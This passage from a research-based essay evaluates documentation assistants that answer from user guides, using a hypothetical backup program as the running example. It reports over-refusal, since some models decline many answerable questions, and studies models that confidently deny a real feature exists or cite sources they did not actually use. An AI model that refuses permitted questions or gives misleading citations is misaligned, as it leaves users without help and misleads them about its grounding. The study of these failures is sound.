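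Bhat, Arawjo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 experienced technical writers for *A Second Set of Eyes* and heard about many of the same problems, although professional writers may do better with user guides than with this documentation, which is mostly for programmers. Writers often have to describe unfinished features that they cannot test. One recalled getting a week to write an 86-page guide. Developers are supposed to check drafts for accuracy, but they have other priorities, and some approve a document without reading it. Thirteen writers mentioned having someone without inside knowledge follow the instructions from start to finish, but this is rare outside tutorials. These are the writers' own accounts, and most come from companies that take documentation seriously enough to employ writers, so conditions elsewhere may be worse.

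Most statements in a maintained guide are very likely true, which is why supplying a guide helps at all. But none of these studies measures what share of the statements in a user guide are false. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (2026) doesn't either. It summarises earlier work by Aghajani and colleagues, who sorted 878 discussions and other records of documentation problems into 162 types, with outdated, incomplete and inconsistent information among the common ones. Because these records are all reports of problems, they show what goes wrong in documentation but not how often.

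Errors may also matter more for an assistant than their share of the guide suggests, because people often ask for help when a program doesn't do what they expected, and a wrong page is one cause of wrong expectations. An administrator whose copy of Tern rejects "90" is more likely to ask about the maximum than one who is happy with 30 days.

### Using agents to keep the guide up to date

A company could respond to all this by having AI agents update the guide whenever the program changes. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, September 2026) tests how well agents do this on 292 items from open-source projects. For each item, the agent gets the project as it was before its documentation changed, plus either a code change or a report of a gap in the documentation. It has to decide whether the documentation needs an update and, if so, write one. It should update the documentation for 205 items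 and leave it alone for the other 87.

A language model scores each update against a list of specific requirements, such as whether the page explains which of two settings takes precedence. If R is the number of requirements that apply, the score is

100 × (requirements met − prohibited errors made) / R

with a minimum of zero. Inventing a command is one example of a prohibited error. The score cannot exceed 60 if the update has a critical defect, such as misstating what the program does or omitting something the reader needs for the main task. The overall score combines the average quality of the updates, D, with the share of the no-change items that the agent correctly left alone, N:

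C = 2DN / (D + N)

The harmonic mean gives a low score to an agent that does well on only one of D and N. On the 117 private items, the best agent used Qwen3.8 Max and scored 47.3 out of 100, with 34.1 for the quality of its updates (D) and 77.1 for leaving no-change items alone (N). An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol wrote better updates (44.1) but left only 48.6% of the no-change items alone, so its overall score was 46.2. It also had the highest share of updates without a critical defect, at 39.0%.

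The agents rarely invented content. Of the 1,267 updates that Liu and colleagues examined, 6.1% contained invented content, while 36.6% had a technical inaccuracy and 45.5% left out something the reader needed to finish the task. One agent was documenting Helm, a tool for installing software on clusters of computers, and wrote in its opening passage that Helm 4 uses a new method by default when installing or upgrading. The new default applies only to fresh installations, and anything installed with Helm 3 keeps the old method after an upgrade unless the user switches. The agent explained this correctly further down, but a documentation assistant that retrieved only the opening passage would give users who are upgrading an answer that is grounded but wrong.

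In 30.1% of cases, the agent found one plausible page to edit and didn't look for others that the same change affected. Agents also sometimes searched the documentation for a feature, found nothing, and concluded that the project had chosen not to document it. An agent maintaining Tern's guide could keep leaving out encryption for this reason.

These scores warrant some caution because each agent tried each item only once. A score of 47.3 also doesn't mean that 47% of the updates were good enough to publish. Some of the 87 no-change labels are based only on the lack of a related documentation change within 90 days, so a few may be cases where the maintainers forgot to update the documentation. Two authors are affiliated with Promptless, which sells documentation agents and might benefit from a finding that general-purpose agents fall short. However, the scoring model agreed with people on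 93.9% of 330 requirements. Newer models will probably do better, but for now, agents can draft corrections to a guide. A company that publishes those drafts unread may be adding errors as well as removing them.

### Passages that don't apply to this user

Many statements in guides, like the one about Helm's new default, are true for some users and false for others. "14 days" is still true for anyone using Tern 4. If only administrators can change the retention period, "you can set it to 60 days" is true only for them. The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed described a similar problem with test environments. Developers check instructions on their own systems, and customers with different systems then find that steps are missing.

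Choosing the right version is hard, even for people building a benchmark to test it. *VersionRAG* (2025) introduces 869 questions about 882 versions of software documents. Two annotators audited 60 of the approved answers and found two that put versions in the wrong order. This error rate of about 3% is acceptable for a benchmark, but it suggests that someone reading quickly could easily make the same mistake.

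One solution is to include the condition in the answer. "In Tern 4, the program keeps backups for 14 days" is true for every reader, and a Tern 5 user can see that it doesn't apply to them. This works well when the passage states its conditions and the user knows which ones they meet, but often neither is true. Many pages don't mention the release they describe, as Ciena's chatbot team found, and beginners may not know which version they have or what an administrator is. An assistant inside the program can look up the version and account type. One on a public website has to ask, which takes the user a few seconds but is usually worthwhile when the answer depends on those details.

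### Claims that need common sense

If grounding required exact wording, hardly any useful answer would be grounded. Some inference is necessary, but it is hard to decide how much to allow. Suppose the guide lists a maximum backup retention of 90 days and a user asks about three months. Three months can be longer than 90 days. July, August and September, for example, have 92 days, so an administrator who has to keep every backup for that full quarter would be two days short.

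Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a passage that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader must know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all the times are for the cinema versions. Not every reader knows this, so readers may disagree about whether the passage supports the claim. The team therefore had five people judge each answer in their experiments.

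Naik, Murthi and colleagues (2026), in *VAKRA*, handle such cases with an intermediate label. VAKRA is an IBM benchmark for agents that use documents together with other sources of data. A language model acts as the judge, splits each answer into claims, and labels each claim:

- *Grounded* means that the claim rephrases the document or follows from it by trivial common sense.
- *Partially grounded* means that it also depends on common-sense knowledge or reasoning that isn't trivial.
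- *Ungrounded* means that it doesn't follow even with the help of common sense.

One ungrounded claim makes the answer ungrounded. If no claim is ungrounded, one partially grounded claim makes the answer partially grounded. The judge can also choose "unsure" when an ambiguity would change the result.

Suppose Tern's restore page contains the sentence "Restoring a file replaces the current version." An assistant might add three claims. "You will lose the changes you made this morning" nearly rephrases that sentence, so a judge would probably label it grounded. "Make a copy of the current file first" relies on knowing that a copy with another name will survive, so it is arguably partially grounded. "Tern moves the replaced file to the recycle bin" is ungrounded, and a user who relied on it could lose a morning's work.

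Other judges would sort these claims differently. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) instructs its judge not to use outside knowledge and to reject a statement that adds any detail the source lacks, "even a plausible one". That rule excludes the claim about the recycle bin, but it probably also excludes the advice to make a copy, which is the most useful sentence of the three. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), by contrast, instructs its grader to accept background information as long as it doesn't contradict the search results. The recycle bin claim might pass under that rule, because nothing on the page contradicts it. Two assistants that are both "95% grounded" may therefore have met very different standards.

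The intermediate label seems the best option for a user guide because it allows ordinary helpfulness while marking the claims that a person should review. But Naik and colleagues don't define "trivial", so the judge has to decide what counts. What is obvious to an experienced administrator may not be obvious to a beginner or to the model.

Under VAKRA's rules, a claim that follows from one part of a document counts as grounded even if another part contradicts it. If someone corrected Tern's maximum on the settings page but forgot the storage page, "60 days" and "90 days" would both be grounded. This is a reasonable definition of support, but it allows grounded answers to contradict each other. Liu and colleagues found that 13.3% of the agents' updates corrected one place and left a related one out of date, so contradictions within guides may become more common if agents maintain more of them.

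### Answers to a different question

An answer can fail to address the question even if all its claims are true and grounded. Suppose an administrator asks whether Tern can keep backups for 90 days, and the assistant replies that Tern keeps them for 30 days by default. The reply is correct, but the administrator still doesn't know whether 90 days is possible. AIS doesn't cover this problem because Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left out relevance to measure attribution by itself.

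Users can often judge whether an answer is relevant, even when they can't judge whether it is true, but only if they know enough to notice a mismatch. The administrator will see that the answer doesn't mention 90 days and will ask again. The user who spent the morning on a report wanted to *look at* yesterday's version, and the assistant explained how to *restore* it. These sound like the same thing to someone who has never used backup software. The right answer might be to restore the file to another folder, if Tern allows it, or to copy the current file first.

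Liu and colleagues saw a similar weakness in agents that write documentation. One agent correctly explained how to select an older version of a standard in a programming library, but didn't mention that the reason to do so was to stay compatible with older software. A reader would need that reason to decide whether to use the setting. Unlike an agent writing a page, an assistant answering a question gets some information about the user's goal from the question itself, but users often ask about the step they think they need and leave out what they are trying to do.

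### Missing warnings and steps

Checks of accuracy usually ignore omissions. The grading instructions in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* class "incomplete but accurate subsets of available information" as free of factual error. That is sensible for a test of hallucination, but it means that an answer giving the steps for restoring a file in Tern would pass even if it left out the warning. Rashkin and colleagues were stricter, telling annotators to mark an answer as not fully attributable if it misrepresents the source by "missing important context". An annotator who saw the whole restore page might well fail the answer for this reason, but an evaluator who checked one claim at a time would pass it because every step is on the page.

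Sometimes the guide itself lacks information that users need, and an assistant that reproduces it perfectly will leave out the same information. Writers interviewed by Bhat and colleagues said that developers may omit facts that seem obvious to them but that users would find essential. One writer also worried that editors could delete the mention of a known problem with a feature because they mistook it for loose wording.

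The definition counts only what the user needs to act safely and succeed. Without that limit, a complete answer about backups would have to include the whole guide, since almost any fact in it could matter to somebody. Somebody still has to decide what the user needs, and the scoring rules for DoGBench are one example of how to do it. Of its 3,273 requirements, 798 are critical, meaning that failing any one of them would be enough to send the update back for revision. Optional examples and rare cases don't qualify. A company could write a similar short list for each common question, and the list for restoring a file would include the warning. Experts will disagree about some items, as the project maintainers did about the less important requirements, but few would disagree about a step that destroys a user's work.

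With a link to the full page, a careful user can find the warning. But people use an assistant largely to avoid reading the page, and clear, accurate steps give them no reason to think there is more to read.

### Fidelity to the guide or truth about the program

There are two views of what an assistant should do. One is that it should report the program's guide faithfully, and that the guide's maintainers are responsible for any errors. The other is that it should tell users how the program really behaves, and that the guide is only a means to that end.

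Fidelity has practical advantages. The assistant can check its answer against the guide before sending it, but it usually cannot check the user's copy of the program. The company has also approved the guide. If the model could override the guide whenever its training suggested something else, it would sometimes correct a mistake, but it would also replace true statements about Tern with what it had learned about other backup programs, and users and support staff could not predict which would happen.

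What the truth standard requires isn't always clear, either. *DocPrism* (2025) notes that when documentation and code disagree, it is often difficult to tell which is wrong. Tern's makers may have meant to keep the 90-day maximum and lowered it by accident in release 5.2. A writer interviewed by Bhat and colleagues said that after a complaint, the company fixes either the documentation or the feature. If Tern's makers restore the old limit, the guide will have been right about what they intended.

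However, the administrator is asking about the program they have today, which deletes backups after 60 days at most. It makes no difference to their client whether the fault lies in the guide or the code. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) says that training models to follow their sources more closely reduces the errors that come from ignoring the source, but increases those that come from "blind acceptance of flawed contexts". An assistant that scores perfectly on fidelity would repeat every mistake in the guide, including some that a less faithful model might not have repeated.

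Fidelity is the better rule for the assistant to follow while answering, because the guide is usually the best evidence it has. Truth is the better standard for the company to use when evaluating answers, which may mean trying the steps in the program. Using both also shows what to repair. If an answer is false and ungrounded, the fault is in the assistant. If it is false but grounded, the company should correct the guide or the program, or make sure the assistant uses the right version.

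Careful wording is not enough to satisfy both standards. "According to the version 5 guide, the maximum is 90 days" is true even though the actual maximum is 60, because it is a claim about the guide. This wording is more honest than a bare "yes", and an experienced administrator will know from it to try the setting before relying on it. But the administrator asked what Tern can do, and most people will read the sentence as an answer to that question.

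## Questions the guide does not answer

Keeping to the guide works only for answerable questions, meaning those whose answers the guide contains or entails. For example, "How long does Tern keep backups?" is answerable from the version 5 guide, but "Does Tern encrypt its backups?" is not, even though the program does encrypt them.

### Five situations and five responses

An assistant may be unable to find an answer in the passages it has retrieved for several reasons, which call for different responses. To cover them all, suppose Tern's guide also states that the program cannot back up network drives.

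| Situation | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| The guide is silent | "Does Tern encrypt its backups?" | Explain that the guide doesn't cover encryption, and refer the user to support |
| The guide states that the feature doesn't exist | "Can Tern back up a network drive?" | Answer no, with a link to the page |
| The search missed the passage | "Can I get back a file from three weeks ago?" | Search again using other words, such as "retention" |
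| The question rests on a false premise | "How do I make Tern keep backups for a year?" | Explain that the guide gives a maximum of 90 days |
| The question is ambiguous | "How do I get the old version back?" | Ask whether the user means a file or the program |

The question about network drives is answerable, and "no" is a complete answer. An assistant that declined to answer would leave the user looking for a setting that doesn't exist. The user who wants to keep backups for a year assumes this is possible, so the assistant has to correct the assumption instead of giving steps. The guide's 90-day limit is out of date, but the user still learns that a year is too long.

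An assistant that has searched the guide once can truthfully write "I found nothing about encryption." To write "The guide doesn't cover encryption," it needs a thorough search or a prompt that contains the whole guide, because the claim is about every page. Even if the guide never mentions encryption, the assistant can't conclude that "Tern doesn't encrypt its backups." That is a claim about the program, and Tern does in fact encrypt them.

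A good refusal also explains what is missing. *Abstain-R1* (2026) measures this separately, by counting how often a model both declines an unanswerable question and correctly explains why it can't be answered. If an agent says that the guide doesn't mention encryption, instead of just "I don't know", the user knows to ask support rather than rephrase the question.

### Sufficient context

At run time, an assistant has only the question and the passages, and it must judge whether the passages are enough to answer from. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question and its passages as having sufficient context if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the passages. "Plausible" means that the answer is of the right kind, such as a length of time for a question about how long Tern keeps backups.

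Software can apply this definition to live questions because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. For the same reason, a passage can be sufficient but wrong, like the table that lists a maximum of 90 days. Passages that contradict each other are insufficient, even though VAKRA's rules would count a claim from either as grounded. When a question is answerable but its context is insufficient, the search usually missed something.

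The team chose 115 difficult pairs of questions and passages from public benchmarks, and people marked each pair as sufficient or insufficient. To test whether a model could reproduce these labels, the team gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition and one worked example. The prompt told it to list the smaller questions that an answer would depend on, answer them, and then decide. It agreed with the human label 93% of the time. Checking whether the known right answer appeared in the passages agreed 81% of the time, but that check can't be used on live questions, where the right answer isn't known.

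The context was insufficient for 45% of the pairs. Of these, GPT-4o answered 15% wrongly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 40%. The five models tested abstained on 50% to 73%, and the few remaining answers were correct. These percentages come from only about 52 questions, and the models date from 2024.

Models often answer correctly even when the context is insufficient, either from memory or by guessing between yes and no, so Joren and colleagues decided against abstaining in every such case. They trained a simple statistical model to predict errors from the sufficiency label and the model's own estimate of its chance of being right. The assistant answers only when the predicted risk is below a chosen threshold. At the same coverage (the share of questions that get an answer), this raised the share of answers that were correct by up to 2 to 10%, compared with using the model's own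 estimate alone. Gemma 27B gained over 10% on one benchmark when it answered only the questions with the lowest predicted risk, but gained nothing on another.

For a documentation assistant, the blunt rule has more to recommend it, because users can't tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one.

Confidence in a finished answer can be very misleading, which is another reason to check the passages directly. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested four methods that examine the answer after the model has written it, using invented news stories so that the model couldn't rely on memory. The methods were barely better than chance at telling sufficient passages from insufficient ones. Some systems ask the same question several times and treat agreement as a sign of confidence. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) found that 59% of the errors from a system with embedding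 search were the same in all five attempts. For example, an assistant that always retrieves the version 4 page will answer "14 days" on every attempt.

### How often models decline when they should

The video game Minecraft keeps getting new features, and its players maintain a detailed wiki, so an old copy of that wiki is a reasonable stand-in for out-of-date software documentation. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) took the wiki as it stood on March 31, 2025, and generated 700 questions that could be answered from it and 300 about things added later. One of the 300 is about how much protection copper horse armor gives, but the old pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond. The models could use their memory as well as the wiki passages, so the right response to these 300 questions was to admit that neither had the answer.

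Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor gave no protection because it was not a recognized item. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and do not count it as a correct abstention. A documentation assistant makes the same mistake if it tells someone using the latest release that a new feature doesn't exist.

The team tested 27 models, some of them with extended reasoning both on and off. On average, the models correctly abstained on 17.1% of the unanswerable questions without retrieval and 56.4% with one search. Letting them request up to two more searches reduced the abstention rate to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed, from 68.5% to 69.3%. The table gives results for some of the newer models, with extended reasoning off where possible.

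| Model | Correct abstentions, one search | Correct abstentions, up to three searches | Answerable questions attempted, one search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3% | 76.0% | 95.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.3% | 66.7% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 70.3% | 52.7% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 60.3% | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 36.0% | 19.7% | 99.0% |

Gemma's score may be slightly too high, because the team also used Gemma to check the questions. Larger or newer models were not reliably better at abstaining. The search missed the intended passage for 9% of the answerable questions, yet GPT-5 mini declined to answer only 2.4% of them, so it must have answered most of the questions with missing passages by using other passages or what it learned in training.

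The fall with repeated searching is a drawback of the agent loops that did well on answerable questions. The design of this loop may be partly to blame, since its prompt had the model check whether the passages were enough to answer but not whether it should answer at all. But extra searches also bring in more passages that are almost relevant, and these seem to make models more willing to answer. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, gave four models different kinds of passages. With passages on the right topic but no real evidence, Gemma 4 abstained 58% of the time, Qwen3.5 42%, gpt-oss 32% and Nemotron under 1%. With passages that held part of the evidence but not the answer, the rates for the first three fell to 43%, 28% and 21%. Most of these conversations already contained a wrong answer from the model or the user, which probably made abstaining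 harder. When the passages did contain the answer, no model abstained more than 2.4% of the time.

An assistant must do more than decline, because the five situations need different responses. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) edited questions that models could answer, or the accompanying passages, to introduce a flaw such as an ambiguity, a contradiction, a false premise or a missing fact. The model had to refuse and choose the right reason. The best scores were 73.0% with a single document (Claude Sonnet 4) and 47.4% with several documents (DeepSeek-R1). Many models could tell that something was wrong but not what it was. An assistant with that weakness might send a user to support when one clarifying question would have been enough.

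Models are especially prone to answering ambiguous questions without asking what the user meant. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with search on three kinds of unanswerable question. The models held back from answering (which included asking for clarification) on about 60% of the questions with unknown answers and 61% of those with false premises, but on only 22% of those that lacked necessary details. Asked "What is the capital of Georgia?", for example, a model tends to choose the country or the state and answer.

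Xie and colleagues also found that search made models less likely to decline to answer, which seems to contradict the Minecraft results. Part of the explanation is that one small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for much of the average drop. Without it, the rate of declining when the answer is unknown doesn't fall at all. The questions also differ. It's clear without a search that the winner of the 2030 World Cup is unknown, but copper horse armor sounds like an ordinary item until a search finds no mention of it.

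In this study, models abstained more often when the retrieved text itself indicated that a question had no answer. A sentence such as "Tern cannot back up network drives" therefore helps the assistant as well as the reader. Writers often leave such sentences out because a guide normally describes what a program does.

The results in *Orbit AI* (2026), a test of question answering for businesses, are more encouraging. A Gemini 3.5 model handled all 20 unanswerable questions correctly, and the much weaker Llama 3.2 handled 15 of them correctly when it had documents. But 20 questions are too few to show that a model is reliable. Most of the models in these tests are small or no longer the newest, so the strongest models may do better. A company would have to test that on its own guide.

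### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep guessing partly because of how developers grade them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores zero. Tuning a model to score well therefore teaches it to guess. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the search fails.

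Their remedy is to choose a confidence level *t*, tell the model what it is, and score answers as follows:

- a right answer earns 1 point
- abstaining earns 0
- a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points

If the model has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore pays only when the model is more than *t* confident. At t = 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, at 0.75 it costs 3, and at 0.9 it costs 9. (The paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

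Suppose Tern's makers try two assistants on 100 questions. Assistant A answers all of them and gets 90 right and 10 wrong. Assistant B gets 78 right and 2 wrong, and abstains on 20. A has the higher plain accuracy, 90% to 78%. But when *t* is 0.75, each wrong answer loses 3 points, so B scores higher, with 78 − 2 × 3 = 72 to A's 90 − 10 × 3 = 60.

Which assistant is better depends on *t*. A has 12 more right answers than B and 8 more wrong ones. If the two performed equally well on the 80 questions that B answered, A got 12 of the other 20 right, or 60%. At *t* = 0.6, each wrong answer loses 1.5 points, so A's 8 extra wrong answers cancel the 12 points from its extra right ones, and both assistants score 75. A is better at lower values of *t* and B at higher ones.

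OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model ranks slightly higher on accuracy alone, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) applied the rule to three commercial products that answer from a customer's documents. The test used 1,000 questions, each asked three times, and a penalty of 4, which corresponds to t = 0.8. All three products were right 97 to 98% of the time when they answered. They differed much more on 18 questions whose answers were missing from the documents. CustomGPT.ai's product answered these 17% of the time, OpenAI's 22% and Google's 98%. Google's product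 had the highest plain accuracy, but OpenAI's had the highest score with the penalty.

The study comes from CustomGPT.ai, though its own product had the lowest penalised score of the three. With only 18 such questions, the difference between 17% and 22% means little, but 98% is clearly different from both. More than half of the answers Google's product gave to these questions were true, but the scoring treated them as wrong because no document supported them. That is strict for public facts, but it makes more sense for a program like Tern, which a model has probably learned very little about. A comparison using only answerable questions would have missed this difference between the products.

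### The price of a refusal

An assistant that always abstains never gives a wrong answer, but it is useless. Some models often refuse questions they could answer. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 26% of questions for which it had enough information, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 3% for GPT-4.1 mini. On the single-document test by Muhamed and colleagues, GPT-4o answered only 4% of the questions it should have refused, but refused more than 60% of those it could have answered.

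Making a model more cautious usually means it answers fewer questions. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, which was trained to abstain. It correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, against 35.7% for the model it was based on, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Julka tried accepting an answer only if three separate checks all rated it low-risk. This raised the share of accepted answers that were correct from 69.7% to 91.9%, but only 7.7% of answers passed, which would be hard to justify in a support department.

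When the agent declines to answer, some users write to support, which takes up staff time and leaves the user waiting, perhaps for a day. Others search old forum posts or ask a general chatbot that has no access to the guide and may answer anyway. In those cases, the refusal protects the company's accuracy figure but leaves the user worse informed.

The scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues treats a refusal as free, but it is easy to extend. If a wrong answer costs *c* points and a refusal costs *r*, answering pays when

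p > (c − r)/(1 + c)

With c = 3 and r = 0, the threshold is 0.75, as before. If each refusal loses 0.6 points, the threshold falls to 0.6, and assistants A and B tie at 60 because B loses 12 points for its 20 refusals. The company therefore has to estimate the right penalty for a refusal before it can say which assistant is better. It could start by checking how many users contact support after a refusal and how long they wait. A refusal that passes the question straight to a person does less harm than one that ends the conversation.

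The threshold can vary by question. A fairly confident guess about which menu to use is often worth giving, because users quickly notice if it is wrong. The assistant should need much stronger evidence to answer a question about restoring files, because a mistake can destroy work. It can also give the part of an answer that the guide supports and leave out a doubtful claim. For "How long does Tern keep backups, and are they encrypted?", a good reply says that Tern keeps backups for 30 days and that the guide doesn't cover encryption.

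## Citations and automatic checks of grounding

Documentation assistants often link to their sources so that users can check the answers. A company can also run software that compares each answer with the guide. Both methods test only grounding, so neither would catch Tern's outdated maximum of 90 days, but they can catch answers that misstate a page or contain made-up information.

### Citation recall and citation precision

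A citation links a statement in an answer to a passage. Evaluators usually score citations by citation recall and citation precision, which Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) defined for human annotators in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. Recall is the share of statements that their cited passages fully support. Precision is the share of citations that help support their statement.

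Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, turned these measures into something software can calculate. They used an entailment model, which is trained to judge whether one text entails another. Let φ(P, s) be 1 if the model finds that the passages P entail the statement s, and 0 if it doesn't. If s cites a set of passages C, then

recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1, and 0 otherwise

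A citation of one passage c counts towards precision if recall(s) = 1 and at least one of these holds:

- φ(c, s) = 1, so the passage supports the statement by itself
- φ(C without c, s) = 0, so the other passages are not enough without it

Suppose a user asks what they should know before relying on Tern, and the assistant replies with four sentences.

| Sentence | Pages cited | Recall | Citations that count |
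|---|---|---|---|
| "Tern keeps backups for 30 days, and restoring a file replaces the current version." | Retention, restore | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| "An administrator can set the retention period to 90 days." | Retention, restore | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| "Tern cannot back up network drives." | None | 0 | None to count |
| "Tern encrypts its backups." | Retention | 0 | 0 of 1 |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so citation recall is 50%. Three of the five citations count, so citation precision is 60%. Citation F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is about 55%.

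The opening sentence needs both of its cited pages because neither contains both facts. The restore page adds no support for the sentence about 90 days. The sentence about network drives is grounded because the guide states it, but it scores zero because it gives the reader no link to follow.

An assistant needs to do well on both measures, because it could get high recall by citing every page after every sentence. High scores on both still don't make an answer useful. Gao and colleagues returned the top search result word for word as the answer and cited it as its own source. The citations were almost perfect, but an extract from the start of the same passage left out much of what the question asked for.

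The precision rule can also penalise good citations. Suppose Tern's guide has an overview page that states both facts in the opening sentence, and the assistant cites it along with the retention and restore pages. The overview alone supports the sentence, so the other two citations stop counting, and precision for that sentence falls from 100% to 33%. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a real case where a reasonable citation for half of a sentence counted as redundant. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) redefines precision so that models can cite several relevant passages without losing points. This seems better for a user guide, since a link to the restore page is useful even if the overview mentions the same fact.

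Early products did poorly on both measures. Liu, Zhang and Liang had people check four search engines that wrote answers with citations, on 1,450 queries each. The citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and only 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. Answers that people found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations, probably because some engines copied from web pages, which made the citations accurate but the answers less relevant. These figures are from early 2023 and are no guide to current products.

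### Where a claim came from

Software can attach citations after the model has written its answer. Gao and colleagues compared this with asking the model to cite passages as it wrote, using ambiguous factual questions and the early 2023 version of ChatGPT. When the model cited from five passages in its prompt, citation recall was 73.6%. When it answered from memory and software then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, recall fell to 26.7%. The answers from memory contained almost as many of the expected facts (38.3% compared with 40.4%), but the software often couldn't find a passage that supported what the model had written.

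Even when the passage supports the claim, it may have had no influence on the answer. A model might produce "30 days" from its training and then cite the retention page because the page agrees. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. It defines a citation as faithful if the model retrieved the passage, the passage supports the statement, and the passage causally affected the statement. Citations that software adds afterwards cannot meet the last condition, and citations that the model writes may fail it too.

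The team tested Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. They gave it questions people had typed into Google, with five Wikipedia passages for each, and recorded its cited answers. They then took a cited phrase from each answer, usually only two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. Since the phrase contained no information by itself, a model that was citing its real source should have ignored it.

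When the phrase was in a random document, the model cited that document for it in 12% of cases. The figure was 57% when the document was relevant to the question but not previously cited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. These figures exclude the roughly one third of cases in which the new answer no longer contained the phrase.

The experiment shows that Command R+ often chose citations partly by matching words. The researchers planted the phrases to attract citations, so the result doesn't show that 57% of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful, although the paper's abstract can be read that way. Citing a document about penguins after "Emperor penguin" has been added to the end is also a milder mistake than citing a random page. The team tested only one model, in a compressed form.

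A user who wants to check an answer mostly needs the cited page to support it. For the company, it matters more whether the model took the claim from the page, because an answer from memory won't change when the guide does. If Tern's makers changed the default retention period from 30 days to 45, a model relying on memory could keep answering "30 days" and linking to a page that now gives 45. Wallat and colleagues point out that changing the relevant fact in a cited document should change either the answer or the evidence the model uses. A company can test this by replacing "30 days" with "45 days" in a private copy of its guide and asking the question again.

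### Whether users notice wrong answers

Links only help users who follow them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated how much they trusted the answers. Some saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. For part of the group, the links were taken at random from other people's questions.

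People trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random, though relevant links increased trust further. Five citations increased trust no more than one did. Participants checked a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%), and checking meant moving the mouse over the number to see the web address. The share who read the page must have been smaller. Participants had little at stake, since they were asking whatever came to mind for a small payment, and an administrator about to promise something to a client may be more careful. But the finding suggests that a company shouldn't rely on links alone as a safety measure.

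In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana, 2024), sixteen people attempted difficult tasks in PowerPoint and Excel with help from two assistants based on GPT-4, one of which retrieved passages from the software's documentation. For PowerPoint, experts rated this assistant's instructions as 64% accurate and the other assistant's as 38%. For Excel, the ratings were 66% and 45%.

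The better instructions did not significantly improve task completion for either program. Nobody finished a task with either assistant. On average, participants got 45% of the way through the PowerPoint tasks and 55% of the way through the Excel tasks with the documentation, compared with 35% and 40% without it. For PowerPoint, 12 of the 16 participants thought the assistant with documentation was accurate, and 8 thought the one without it was. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real benefit, but it does show that people had trouble judging the instructions.

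Users may quickly discover that a step doesn't work, for instance because a menu item is missing, without concluding that the answer was wrong. In one case, a participant tried to follow the plain model's instruction to choose a "zigzag" option that PowerPoint doesn't have, couldn't find it, and went on trusting the assistant. More than half of the participants had similar trouble matching wrong instructions to the program, and they tended to blame their own inexperience. One of them said, "I literally gave it gibberish and still it works." Only three recognised that such assistants' answers are sometimes false.

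Experience helps people spot errors only to some extent. In Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues' *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), 12 programmers compared ChatGPT's answers with forum answers and failed to identify the incorrect ones 39% of the time. All of them tested code from at least one answer. They were most likely to miss errors they could check only by running the program or reading long documentation. ChatGPT's answers came from GPT-3.5, which made many more mistakes than current models, but rarer mistakes are not necessarily easier to spot.

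### How an automatic check works

Software can check every answer, including the nine in ten whose links nobody looks at. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a typical process. A language model extracts the statements from an answer, compares each one with the retrieved text and labels it, and a simple program then counts the labels. A fuller version has four steps.

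**Splitting.** A language model breaks the answer into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. Suppose Tern's assistant writes, "Tern keeps backups for 30 days, but administrators can raise this to 90. Restoring one won't affect your current files." This becomes three claims:

- Tern keeps backups for 30 days by default.
- Administrators can raise Tern's backup retention period to 90 days.
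- Restoring a Tern backup does not affect the user's current files.

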